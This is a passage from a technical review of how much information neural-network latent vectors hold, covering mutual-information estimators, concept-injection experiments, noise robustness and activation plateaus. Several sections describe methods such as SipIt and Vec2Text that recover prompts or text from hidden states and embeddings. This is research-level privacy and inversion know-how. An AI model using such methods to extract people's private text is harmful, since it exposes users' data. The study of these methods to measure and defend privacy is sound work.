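A probe needs a labelled property. Other methods are designed to estimate I(X;T) for the whole input from N sampled pairs of an input x and its vector t. They still need something that makes the true value finite, such as noise in the network, but they don't require the noise distribution to be known.

Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances. For each pair, the estimator finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many inputs lie within this distance of x, giving n_X, and how many vectors lie within it of t, giving n_T. If X and T were independent, about n_X·n_T/N pairs would be close in both respects by chance. The actual number is k, so the estimate is roughly the average of

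log₂(k·N / (n_X·n_T)).

With 10,000 pairs, k = 5 and both counts equal to 50, we would expect 0.25 pairs in the neighbourhood by chance. The actual number is 5, or 20 times as many, so the estimate is about 4.3 bits. Since n_X and n_T can't be much smaller than k, the estimate can't greatly exceed log₂(N/k), which is 11 bits in this example. In thousands of dimensions, a vector's nearest neighbour is often not much closer than any other vector, which makes the counts less informative.

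MINE trains a neural network to give a high score f(x,t) to genuine pairs and a low score to pairs that the experimenter has shuffled. It relies on the inequality

I(X;T) ≥ E[f] − ln E′[e^f],

where E is the average over genuine pairs, E′ is the average over shuffled pairs, and the result is in nats. The second average can depend heavily on very rare shuffled pairs with very high scores. A finite sample will probably miss them, which makes the estimate too high.

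InfoNCE uses a multiple-choice test to compute a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and latent vectors. A network is given an input and N vectors, and must pick the one that belongs to the input. The bound is log₂ N minus the network's loss in bits, so with 1,024 candidates it can't exceed 10 bits, even for a perfect network.

Other methods also depend on sample size. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, provided the bound is correct with at least 99% probability for every distribution. If N is at least 50, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, or about 47 bits for a million samples and 67 bits for a billion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives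 a related result with a limit of ln N, or about 20 bits for a million samples.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If someone draws a pool of 100 trillion pairs from the true distribution and gives an experimenter a million of them chosen at random, the sample will contain no repeats about 99.5% of the time, so it will look just like a sample from the original distribution. But the mutual information within the pool can't exceed log₂ of its size, or about 47 bits, so a procedure that has to be right in both cases can't report more than that.

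Such a procedure would need more than 10¹²⁶⁰ samples to certify the 8,400 bits that the capacity formula gave for a vector with 3,584 coordinates. A general-purpose lower bound alone therefore can't support a claim that a latent vector holds thousands of bits.

The theorem covers only guarantees that hold without assumptions about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies, each by training a model to minimise cross-entropy, and subtracting one from the other. On artificial data, this worked better than existing lower bounds, but it gives up the guarantee. Probes can also avoid the limit if the experimenter chooses the labels at random, because H(Y) is then known in advance rather than estimated from the sample. The same applies to decoding a long random message from a vector.

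### Discrete codes checked against a known answer

To study how far ahead language models plan, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the latent vectors computed from a prompt and those computed later, when the model writes its answer. They train a VQ-VAE, a network that replaces a block of latent vectors with the number of one entry in a "codebook" and is trained to reconstruct the block from that entry. Since each block becomes a single number, they can estimate the mutual information between two blocks by counting how often each combination of numbers occurs. Unlike the fixed bins of the earlier compression studies, the codes are learned from the data.

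They tested this on pairs with a known answer. A is one of 1,024 equally likely values, and B equals A with probability p and is otherwise one of the remaining values at random. The mutual information is

I(A;B) = 10 − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂ 1,023 bits,

which is about 8.5 bits for p = 0.9 and 4 bits for p = 0.5. This is a case where Fano's inequality is exact. The researchers then represented each value of A by 84,480 numbers from the inside of a small GPT-style model, and each value of B by a vector of 768 numbers. Despite its size, the first block conveys only the 10 bits needed to identify A.

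For every codebook size, the estimates ranked the different values of p correctly, and they came closer to the reference as the codebook grew. The ranking also held when each value had 16 different blocks, even if the blocks came from unrelated texts. A version of usable information failed the simplest of these tests. The researchers rescaled the estimates and the reference for each codebook before comparing them, so the results support using the method to compare conditions but don't validate the absolute number of bits.

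Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make the same restriction. A codebook with 256 entries can't convey more than 8 bits, and in one of their tasks it had to represent an average of 591,360 numbers, so it must lose much of the original information. In an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and the code for a later step fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but it remained high in a path-finding task, which requires more planning. For short paths, a model trained in the usual way had 7.6 times as much measured information about a correct path it hadn't chosen as about a decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

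They also argue that probes can mislead because some targets are easier to predict than others. For example, a probe can predict a constant without error, although no vector contains information about a constant. This criticism is valid for comparisons of raw losses or accuracies, but it doesn't apply to the bound H(Y) − loss, since H(Y) is zero for a constant.

### Bits from a confusion matrix

An experimenter can also put a known piece of information into a model and measure how much of it reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer language model. They chose one of nine concepts, such as love, bread or programming, and added a vector representing it to the model's middle layers while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model to pick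 the concept from a numbered list.

For each injected concept, they recorded the probability of every answer and averaged the results over five orders of the list. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the latent vectors of an earlier layer, so they didn't have to train a probe. The result is a confusion matrix with a row for each injected concept and a column for each answer. Since they injected all nine equally often, the mutual information is

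I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept),

with a maximum of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. At layer 62, it was 0.61 bits with a basic prompt and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a text arguing that language models can observe their own internal states. The table shows part of the matrix for the longer prompt.

| Concept | Probability of this answer when injected (%) | Average probability over all nine injections (%) |
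|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7 | 43.0 |
| Truth | 95.6 | 32.1 |
| Love | 38.9 | 4.8 |
| Death | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model almost always recognised programming, but it also answered "programming" for many other concepts. Mutual information accounts for this bias and also counts the information in wrong answers, which accuracy ignores. The average accuracy over the nine concepts was about 30%, from which Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only 0.18 bits of mutual information. The full matrix gives 1.05 bits because the wrong answers also depended on the injected concept.

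The answer is computed from the latent vectors, so they hold at least as much information about the concept as the answer does, and possibly much more. With the best of the 24 prompts, the answer gave 1.66 bits about the concept. The highest values for two larger models were 0.92 bits for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the option "no injection" and rescaled the remaining probabilities before calculating these figures. The figures therefore measure how well the answers distinguish the concepts if the model names one, and a user who asked the model could learn less.

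## Recovering the input from the vector, with and without noise

Picking one of nine concepts can convey at most 3.17 bits. Researchers can test for much more by having a decoder reconstruct a whole message from a latent vector alone. Suppose an experimenter draws 100 words at random from a list of 100,000 and stores them in a vector. The words carry 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,661, bits, so if a decoder always recovers them, the vector must hold at least that many. With ordinary text the count is less exact, because a decoder that has learned the language can predict some of the words without the vector.

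### How much text a single vector can carry

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the longest text that one vector can make a language model reproduce. They kept the model frozen and gave it a trainable vector before the text, as if it were a token embedding. For each text, they trained a separate vector to raise the probability that the model gave to each next token. They counted a length as a success if the model, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens, ranked the right token first more than 99% of the time.

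Some of this success comes from the model's knowledge of English. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also used sequences of random words and calculated an "information gain", which is the model's total cross-entropy loss on the text without the vector minus its loss with the vector.

| Model | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain, books (bits) | Gain, random words (bits) |
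|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

For the largest model, the longest book text recovered from a vector was twice as long as the longest random one, but the gains in bits were similar. The limit therefore seems to depend on how much uncertainty the vector has to remove, not on the number of tokens. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as the books, so the results were probably not due to memorisation. The gain is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum, because it uses the model's loss in place of the text's true entropy, which may be lower.

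The vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 coordinates and occupies 32,768 bits. Its gain of 2,120 bits is about 6% of that, or roughly one bit per coordinate. By the capacity formula, no encoding could transmit this much through the vector if the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.56 times the signal's. Recovering the input from the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues found might fail at much weaker noise.

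These figures describe attainable capacity, and ordinary vectors may hold far less. The optimisation starts with the finished text and searches for a vector that suits that text alone. Normally, the vector in that position is the embedding of one token, which conveys at most 17 bits. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that have to compute a vector directly from a text can usually store no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can read from a vector optimised for the purpose. A latent-reasoning model produces its own vectors and may not use their capacity as efficiently.

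### Whether every prompt has its own vector

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) claims that the vectors a language model computes in ordinary use almost surely determine the whole prompt. Its theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. According to the theorem, if the initial weights are random, the probability that any two different prompts produce the same vector at their last position is zero, both before and after training.

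The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a one-variable polynomial is zero either everywhere or only at isolated points. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which the two vectors differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none, so the result still holds after training.

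They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 at the end.

Like exact mutual information, the theorem is of limited use as a measure of content, because it holds equally for untrained and trained models. Nikolaou and colleagues call the vectors lossless and conclude that probes don't fail because of missing information. That is correct for a decoder with unlimited precision and computing power, but real decoders are limited in both.

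Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, needs the model's weights and the latent vectors at every position of one layer. It recovers the prompt from left to right.

1. Append a candidate token to the text recovered so far and run the model.
2. Compare the vector at the new position with the observed one.
3. If they match, keep the token and move on. Otherwise try another candidate, using gradients to pick a promising one.

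The left-to-right order makes the search manageable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires at most a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take 50,000²⁰. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens.

The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it, which they leave to future work. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a decoder on 500,000 single vectors from GPT-2. The decoder got 7.8% of the tokens right and did not recover any prompt exactly.

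Even when a decoder has the vectors from all positions, its success depends on how extensively it searches. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, optimise a continuous stand-in for each token and choose a real token only at the end. On ten-token texts from the web, they recovered 66.9% exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SipIt recovered all 100 texts on which they compared the methods. GPT-2 computes the vectors in the same way each time, so the differences come from the decoders.

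### How much noise exact recovery can withstand

Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SipIt still recovers the prompt from disturbed vectors if the error at each position is shorter than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. The observed vector is then closer to the correct token's vector than to any other candidate's.

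Random noise is much less harmful than this worst case. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates and Δ is 0.129, the smallest distance found halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each coordinate has a total length of about 64σ, so the guarantee requires σ to be below about 0.001. But a wrong candidate can be mistaken for the right one only because of the part of the noise that points towards it, and that part has standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.01, the noise is five times as long as the gap, but the chance of confusing two candidates 0.129 apart is less than one in ten billion. So a decoder that picked the nearest of 128,000 candidates would almost always be right.

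How much noise recovery can withstand depends on the distances between vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between vectors grows about 600-fold from the first layer to the last. If an experimenter added the same noise to every layer, recovery could look far more robust at the last layer than at the first, even though the vectors identify the prompt at both.

### Noise on text embeddings

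In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) added noise to text embeddings, single vectors that search systems use to find texts with similar meanings. They then measured how well the texts could be reconstructed and how well the noisy embeddings performed on a task. Their reconstruction method, Vec2Text, trains one network to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. In each round, it computes the embedding of the current guess, compares it with the target embedding and uses the difference to propose a better text.

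Vec2Text's initial guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open embedding model. After 50 rounds in which it kept several candidates at a time, Vec2Text recovered 92% of the passages exactly. It was much less successful with longer texts, recovering 8% of passages of about 81 tokens exactly from OpenAI embeddings.

Morris and colleagues then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ to every coordinate. They measured search quality on 15 collections of texts, and measured reconstruction with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping sequences of words. At λ = 0.001, search quality was unchanged and BLEU fell by about 10%. (The paper's text gives this level as 0.1, which looks like a misprint because the paper also reports that noise above 0.01 severely harms both measures.) At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by only 2%, but BLEU fell by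 87%.

These results don't show that the noise erased the wording and left the topic, because Morris and colleagues had trained Vec2Text on clean embeddings. They acknowledge that training it on noisy ones might improve recovery. By a rough calculation, if an embedding has 768 coordinates and a length of 1, noise of 0.01 leaves a capacity of about 1,460 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most about 480 bits. The embedding may hold less than its capacity, but the noise level alone doesn't rule out recovery.

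A later replication gives more reason to suspect that the decoder limits recovery. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, found the same trend with noise on five collections. When they rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, BLEU on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, dropped from 59.1 to 19.0, while the search score stayed at 0.281. Eight bits still allow 256 values per coordinate, which is ample for a short passage, so Vec2Text probably relies on finer detail than it needs in principle. Vec2Text is also sensitive to length. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages from OpenAI embeddings with a decoder trained for that length. That decoder was not public, so Seputis and colleagues used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8%.

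Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, recover hidden prompts from a language model's responses. A trained encoder turns the responses into vectors in the model's latent space, and the frozen model decodes these into a prompt. Any information a response contains about the prompt must have passed through the latent vectors that produced it, so successful recovery sets a minimum for how much information those vectors jointly held. Ye and colleagues also added noise to the responses by swapping words or replacing them with synonyms or random words. GPT-2's uncertainty about the prompt and the quality of its reconstructions then changed sharply. Because this noise was applied to words and not vectors, the experiment doesn't measure how much noise a latent vector can tolerate.

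### Sensitive directions and revealing directions

Bell investigated whether noise can hide the prompt in a latent vector without ruining the model's predictions. The analysis uses two matrices. The first, the Fisher information matrix F, describes how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the vector. Shifting the vector by a small amount δ changes the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. The second describes the directions in which the vectors of different prompts differ.

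Suppose a latent vector has two coordinates with Fisher information 100 and 0.01, and no interaction between them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the sensitive coordinate changes the prediction by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. On the other coordinate, it takes noise with a standard deviation of 10 to produce the same change. Noise can therefore blur together prompts that differ by a few units in only the insensitive coordinate, with little effect on the prediction. Blurring a difference of a few units in the sensitive coordinate would take enough noise to ruin the prediction.

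In Mistral-7B, an open language model with 4,096 coordinates per vector, 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the measured sensitivity. This concentration is partly due to the small sample. Bell used 200 gradients, which span at most 200 directions, and the two halves of the sample gave different sets of sensitive directions. The differences between prompts were spread more evenly. Across ten models, the 128 most sensitive directions contained about as much of the distance between neighbouring prompts as 128 random directions would, which is about 18% for a vector with 4,096 coordinates.

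The sensitive directions don't necessarily contain what the model needs for its prediction. When Bell removed all 128 of these directions from Mistral-7B's vectors, the prediction changed by only 0.06 nats, but it changed by several nats when Bell kept them and removed everything else. The Fisher matrix describes the effect of small shifts, and erasing a whole component is usually a large shift. The removal results were reversed in GPT-2.

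Bell then added noise to vectors from the middle of Mistral-7B and used a decoder to pick the prompt from 500 candidates by finding the nearest clean vector. The decoder still identified 93% to 95% of the prompts under three simple kinds of noise, each strong enough to change the prediction by about 7 nats. A 7-nat change means the probabilities of the tokens the model would have chosen fall by a factor of about 1,100 on geometric average, which makes the prediction practically useless. By Fano's inequality, 94% accuracy implies that the noisy vector still holds at least 8.1 of the 9.0 bits needed to identify one of 500 equally likely prompts.

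Bell also concentrated the noise in 128 directions, chosen to make the prompts hard to tell apart while damaging the prediction as little as possible. With about the same damage to the prediction, the decoder's accuracy fell to 7%. But a decoder that took the shape of the noise into account, and gave little weight to the noisy directions, identified every prompt, because the remaining directions had no noise and still contained the information it needed.

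Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise. None of them kept the model's top choice for the next token unchanged at least half the time while also limiting the best of these decoders to identifying the prompt at most half the time. This is the "empty middle" in the paper's title.

In another experiment, Bell gave a decoder GPT-2's vectors from all 32 positions of a prompt and trained it on vectors with the same kind of noise as in the test.

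| Noise | Prompts recovered exactly (%) | Tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Equal on all coordinates, σ = 5 | 22.6 | 95.3 |
| Scaled by Fisher information, σ = 5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

With equal noise, the rate of exact recovery fell by three quarters, but the decoder still got 95.3% of the tokens right. If errors were independent, a decoder with that accuracy would recover about 21% of 32-token prompts exactly, so most of the apparent drop comes from requiring every token to be correct.

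The last row is hard to compare with the one above it, even though both have σ = 5. The scaled noise in each coordinate has a variance of σ² divided by that coordinate's Fisher information, so it is very strong where the Fisher information is small. In a GPT-style model of similar size that Bell trained, the Fisher information of all 768 coordinates added up to about 0.2. If GPT-2 is similar, the scaled noise was typically at least 60 times as strong as the equal noise. The result therefore doesn't show that the shape of the noise stopped the decoder.

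Architecture can also change how much a model's sensitive directions overlap with the differences between prompts. Bell trained models that compute their predictions from a narrow part of each vector and keep a wider part as memory. The overlap was much smaller in these models, but they were clearly worse at predicting text.

### Two noise levels that do not coincide

These experiments can show whether reconstruction fails at the same noise level that begins to harm task performance. If it did, a single noise tolerance might describe the vector's content reasonably well.

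| Vector and disturbance | Recovery of the input | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GTR embedding, noise of 0.01 (Morris and colleagues) | BLEU falls to 13% of its original value | Search quality falls by 2% |
| GTR embedding, rounding to 8 bits (Seputis and colleagues) | BLEU falls from 59.1 to 19.0 | Search score stays at 0.281 |
| Mistral-7B vector, simple noise (Bell) | 93–95% of prompts identified | Prediction changes by about 7 nats |

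The noise level that prevents recovery of the input can be lower or higher than the level that makes the vector less useful. GTR embeddings still work well for search with noise of 0.01, but Vec2Text can recover very little of the text at that level. In Mistral-7B, noise that ruins the model's predictions still leaves nearly every prompt identifiable. A single noise-tolerance figure therefore cannot measure both what a vector reveals about the input and what the model can still do with it.

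These tasks tolerate different amounts of noise partly because they require different amounts of detail. A search system only has to find texts on a similar subject, whereas Vec2Text has to recover every word. Bell's decoder only has to choose among 500 prompts, which takes about 9 bits, while recovering a 32-token text can take hundreds. There is therefore no single noise level at which recovery of the input fails.

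The weakest part of this comparison is the decoder in the embedding studies. Retraining Vec2Text on noisy embeddings might let it reconstruct text despite more noise, which could shrink or even reverse the gap between the two levels. Bell's result for Mistral-7B is less open to this objection, because a better decoder could only identify more prompts from the same noisy vectors.

### Fisher information as a limit on every decoder

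A decoder's failure to recover the input doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a better decoder may exist. Proof would require a minimum error that no decoder can beat, which Fisher information can provide. The matrix needed here describes how strongly the noisy latent vector responds to a change in the input x. It differs from Bell's F, which describes how the model's output responds to a shift in the latent vector.

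Let f(x) be the latent vector, let A be the matrix of its slopes with respect to x, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The Fisher information about the input is then

J = AᵀA/σ².

According to the Cramér–Rao bound, the errors of any unbiased decoder (one that is right on average for every input) have a covariance of at least J⁻¹. Suppose the latent vector is (4x₁, x₂) and σ is 0.2. Then J is diagonal with entries 400 and 25, so the standard error is at least 0.05 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, and both bounds double if σ doubles.

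If the latent vector instead contains only the sum 4x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 4 leaves the vector unchanged. J is zero in that direction and has no inverse, so no unbiased decoder can recover the two inputs separately. Adding pixel noise, as Ma and colleagues do, does not reveal this kind of loss.

A biased decoder can make smaller errors by favoring likely inputs. The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the bound, allows for this. For a scalar input, the average squared error of any decoder is at least 1/(J + J₀), where J is averaged over inputs and J₀ is the Fisher information of the input's prior distribution. For a Gaussian input of variance 1, J₀ is 1. If the latent vector copies this input, J is the SNR γ, and the limit is 1/(1 + γ), which equals the error of the best decoder in the I-MMSE relation.

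This link between noise and recoverability is rigorous but holds in only one direction. A high minimum error proves that precise recovery is impossible, but a low one doesn't prove that it is possible, because slopes describe only how the vector changes near a given input. If f(x) = x², for example, the slope at x = 3 is steep, yet no decoder can distinguish 3 from −3 because both give 9.

The bound also requires continuous inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel. Tokens are discrete, so recovering text depends on how many standard deviations of noise separate the vectors of two candidates. Bell proves a limit of this kind. Suppose the noise changes the prediction by at most K nats, according to the small-shift estimate, and the latent vector has d coordinates. If we measure each direction in units of its sensitivity, the noise variances add up to at most 2K, so at least one direction has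 a noise variance of at most 2K/d. With K = 1 and d = 4,096, a shift of one unit in that direction is at least 45 standard deviations long, so an observer would almost never miss it.

However, real prompts may not differ in that direction. Bell acknowledges that the theorem covers more shifts than actual prompts produce and doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 combinations failed. The theorem rules out Gaussian noise that hides every possible difference while only slightly worsening the prediction, but it gives no minimum error for reconstructing a particular text.

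## The objection that noise tests measure sensitivity

Bell's noise made Mistral-7B's predictions almost useless but left nearly every prompt identifiable. According to the main objection to noise-robustness tests, there was little reason to expect the damage to predictions to match the loss of information. When an experimenter adds noise to a latent vector in a frozen network, the effect on the output depends on how the later layers respond. The mutual information I(X;T) doesn't depend on those layers. It describes how the vector varies across inputs, whereas an experimenter can measure the response to noise with a single input. If a network always received the same input, its latent vector would hold no information, but noise could still ruin the output.

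Let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how the output responds to each coordinate of the latent vector. Small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate moves the output by an average squared distance of about σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The slopes depend on the later layers' weights and on the current vector. The formula does not include how many other vectors the network could have produced.

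Noise tolerance is not a reliable proxy for the amount of information in a latent vector, because it also varies with redundancy, scale, the direction of the noise and what the later layers use. Any of these can affect it more than the amount of information does.

### Three vectors under the same noise

In a hypothetical experiment, three latent vectors each have 100 coordinates, and every coordinate is either +1 or −1. The experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate.

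Vector A repeats one random bit in all 100 coordinates, and the later layers average the coordinates and output the sign. Averaging reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, so the probability of a wrong sign is less than 1 in 10²³.

Vector B stores 100 independent bits, and the later layers output the sign of each coordinate. Each sign is wrong 16% of the time, and the chance that all 100 are right is about 3 in 100 million. Even so, each noisy sign carries 0.37 bits of information about the stored bit, so the 100 signs together carry 37 bits.

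Vector C also stores 100 independent bits, but no later layer reads them, so noise changes nothing.

| Vector | Information without noise (bits) | Information left in the noisy signs (bits) | Output bits that noise makes wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 37 | 16 |
| C | 100 | 37 | 0 |

Measuring information by robustness would rank A above B, although A holds a hundredth as much information, and C above B, although the two hold the same amount. A coordinate can also be sensitive to noise without holding any information. If it is always 0 and the next layer multiplies it by 1,000, even slight noise in it disrupts the output.

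The objection doesn't affect the upper bound that noise tolerance puts on how many bits a task needs. For vector A, the eigenvalue formula gives a bound of 3.3 bits, and the task needs 1. Vector C holds 100 bits, but the task needs none of them, so the bound can't be used to estimate how many bits the vector holds.

### Rescaling and bypass

If every coordinate of vector B becomes ten times as large and the next layer divides by ten, noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never flips a sign, although B still holds 100 bits.

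An experimenter can allow for this by setting the noise relative to the vector's norm, but the norm can also mislead. Vector B has a norm of 10, so noise with 10% of that length has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, and the later layers read every bit correctly. If the vector had an extra coordinate that was always 100 and that the later layers ignored, its norm would rise to about 100, the same 10% rule would give a standard deviation of 1, and the later layers would misread 16% of the bits. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds random directions to latent vectors at strengths proportional to each network's typical norm, and acknowledges that this does not guarantee equal disruption across networks.

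The model may also produce the answer without using the vector. In a language model, the computation for a later token can use the question directly through attention, which combines information from different positions. If the 100 bits in vector B also reach the later layers by another path, and those layers rely on the second copy, no amount of noise in B will affect the output. The Coconut model still solved 12.59% of the GSM8k problems when noise had completely replaced its latent vectors, so it must have got those answers from the question itself or by luck.

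### Information that later layers do not use

Vector C is an extreme case, but language models also fail to use information that their vectors hold. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model chose correctly among about 50 candidate answers 25.5% of the time. When it was wrong, a linear probe identified the correct answer from the final layer's vectors 73.9% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the model's accuracy implies that its choices conveyed at least 0.65 bits about the correct answer. The same formula gives about 3.35 bits for the probe, but this is a rough guide because it covers only the trials that the model got wrong.

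Probes can also find information whose removal makes little difference. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two latent states. Linear probes could decode many properties of Sudoku, maze and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from these states, but erasing the corresponding directions had effects that were weak or similar to those of erasing random directions. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing research established that a language model's latent vectors are rich and redundant compared with its output.

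Sensitivity and decodable information can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object vectors, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A noise test would probably find the middle-layer vectors fragile and the final-layer ones robust, the opposite of what we would expect if the test measured content.

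### Plateaus and stable regions

Experiments on language models show how strongly the later layers affect the response to noise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran ten-token texts through GPT-2 Small and rotated the last token's latent vector near the start of the model. They rotated it in random directions without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, where the vector keeps 77% of the original and gains a random component 64% as long. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such "activation plateau".

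Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model corrects errors. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than they have coordinates, which is called superposition. The features then interfere slightly with one another, and the layers need a way to suppress the interference. A reader proposed a simpler explanation in the online discussion of the experiment. If a model is right about ordinary text, and the right answer rarely depends on small variations, then its output must be stable around the vectors that ordinary text produces. On either account, a plateau reflects how the later layers respond to small disturbances.

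Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, tested this more directly in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token, moved step by step from one text's latent vector to the other's, and recorded the effect at several later layers. The more layers the vector had passed through, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the jump between them. The starting vector was the same for every layer they recorded, so its content can't explain the difference.

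They also traced the plateaus to the feedforward blocks in the transformer's layers, which process each token's vector separately. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the feedforward outputs fixed at their average, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks, the other part of each layer, had little effect.

Plateaus also change with training and model size. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one prompt's vector into another's for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In trained models, the output typically stayed almost constant, jumped near the midpoint, then stayed almost constant again. They call the flat areas "stable regions". In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. The jumps became sharper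 as training progressed and were sharper in larger models.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers both untrained and trained models, so the exact information about the prompt is the same in both, even though they react very differently to disturbance. Large stable regions aren't evidence of rich content, either. If the output depended only on which region a vector was in, it could convey at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of regions, and fewer regions fit in the space when they are larger.

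Vectors with no content can be locally robust. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared vectors computed from real text with synthetic vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Both kinds lay in "basins", regions where the layers spread nearby vectors apart less than elsewhere. The amount of spreading at the vector itself did not distinguish real vectors from synthetic ones.

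The difference appeared in pairs of vectors. Two real vectors usually had a barrier between them, a zone in which the layers pushed vectors apart, while two synthetic vectors usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier separated real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. This fits the definition of mutual information, which concerns how well vectors from different inputs can be told apart.

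But the evidence on synthetic vectors is mixed. In GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel's random vectors had no plateaus, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found none around vectors assembled from learned features. Finlayson and colleagues removed nearly all of the context in some experiments to isolate the feedforward blocks, so their results may not carry over fully to normal use. Still, their work is a useful check on the other four studies of plateaus and stable regions described above, because Heimersheim is an author of all four.

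### Directions that matter more than others

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved a vector towards another real vector than towards a random one. They suggested that a real difference concentrates the disturbance on relatively few features, pushing them past the level that the model can correct. Random noise spreads the same disturbance over many features.

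This comparison turned out to be flawed. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that moving towards another vector also subtracts part of the original, which by itself damages the output. They therefore used the difference between two other vectors as the direction and tested it on about 2 million tokens. Differences between real vectors then had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the original report that he was less confident in the result.

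Both kinds of difference still changed the output more than isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. A standard test that adds equal, independent noise to every coordinate can therefore overstate a model's robustness to disturbances that resemble the natural variation of its vectors.

Differences between real vectors may matter more when disturbances are very small. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) measured slopes in GPT-2 rather than the effects of larger shifts. From layer 3 onwards, the model's loss was more sensitive along differences between real vectors than along random directions, even random directions with matching covariance.

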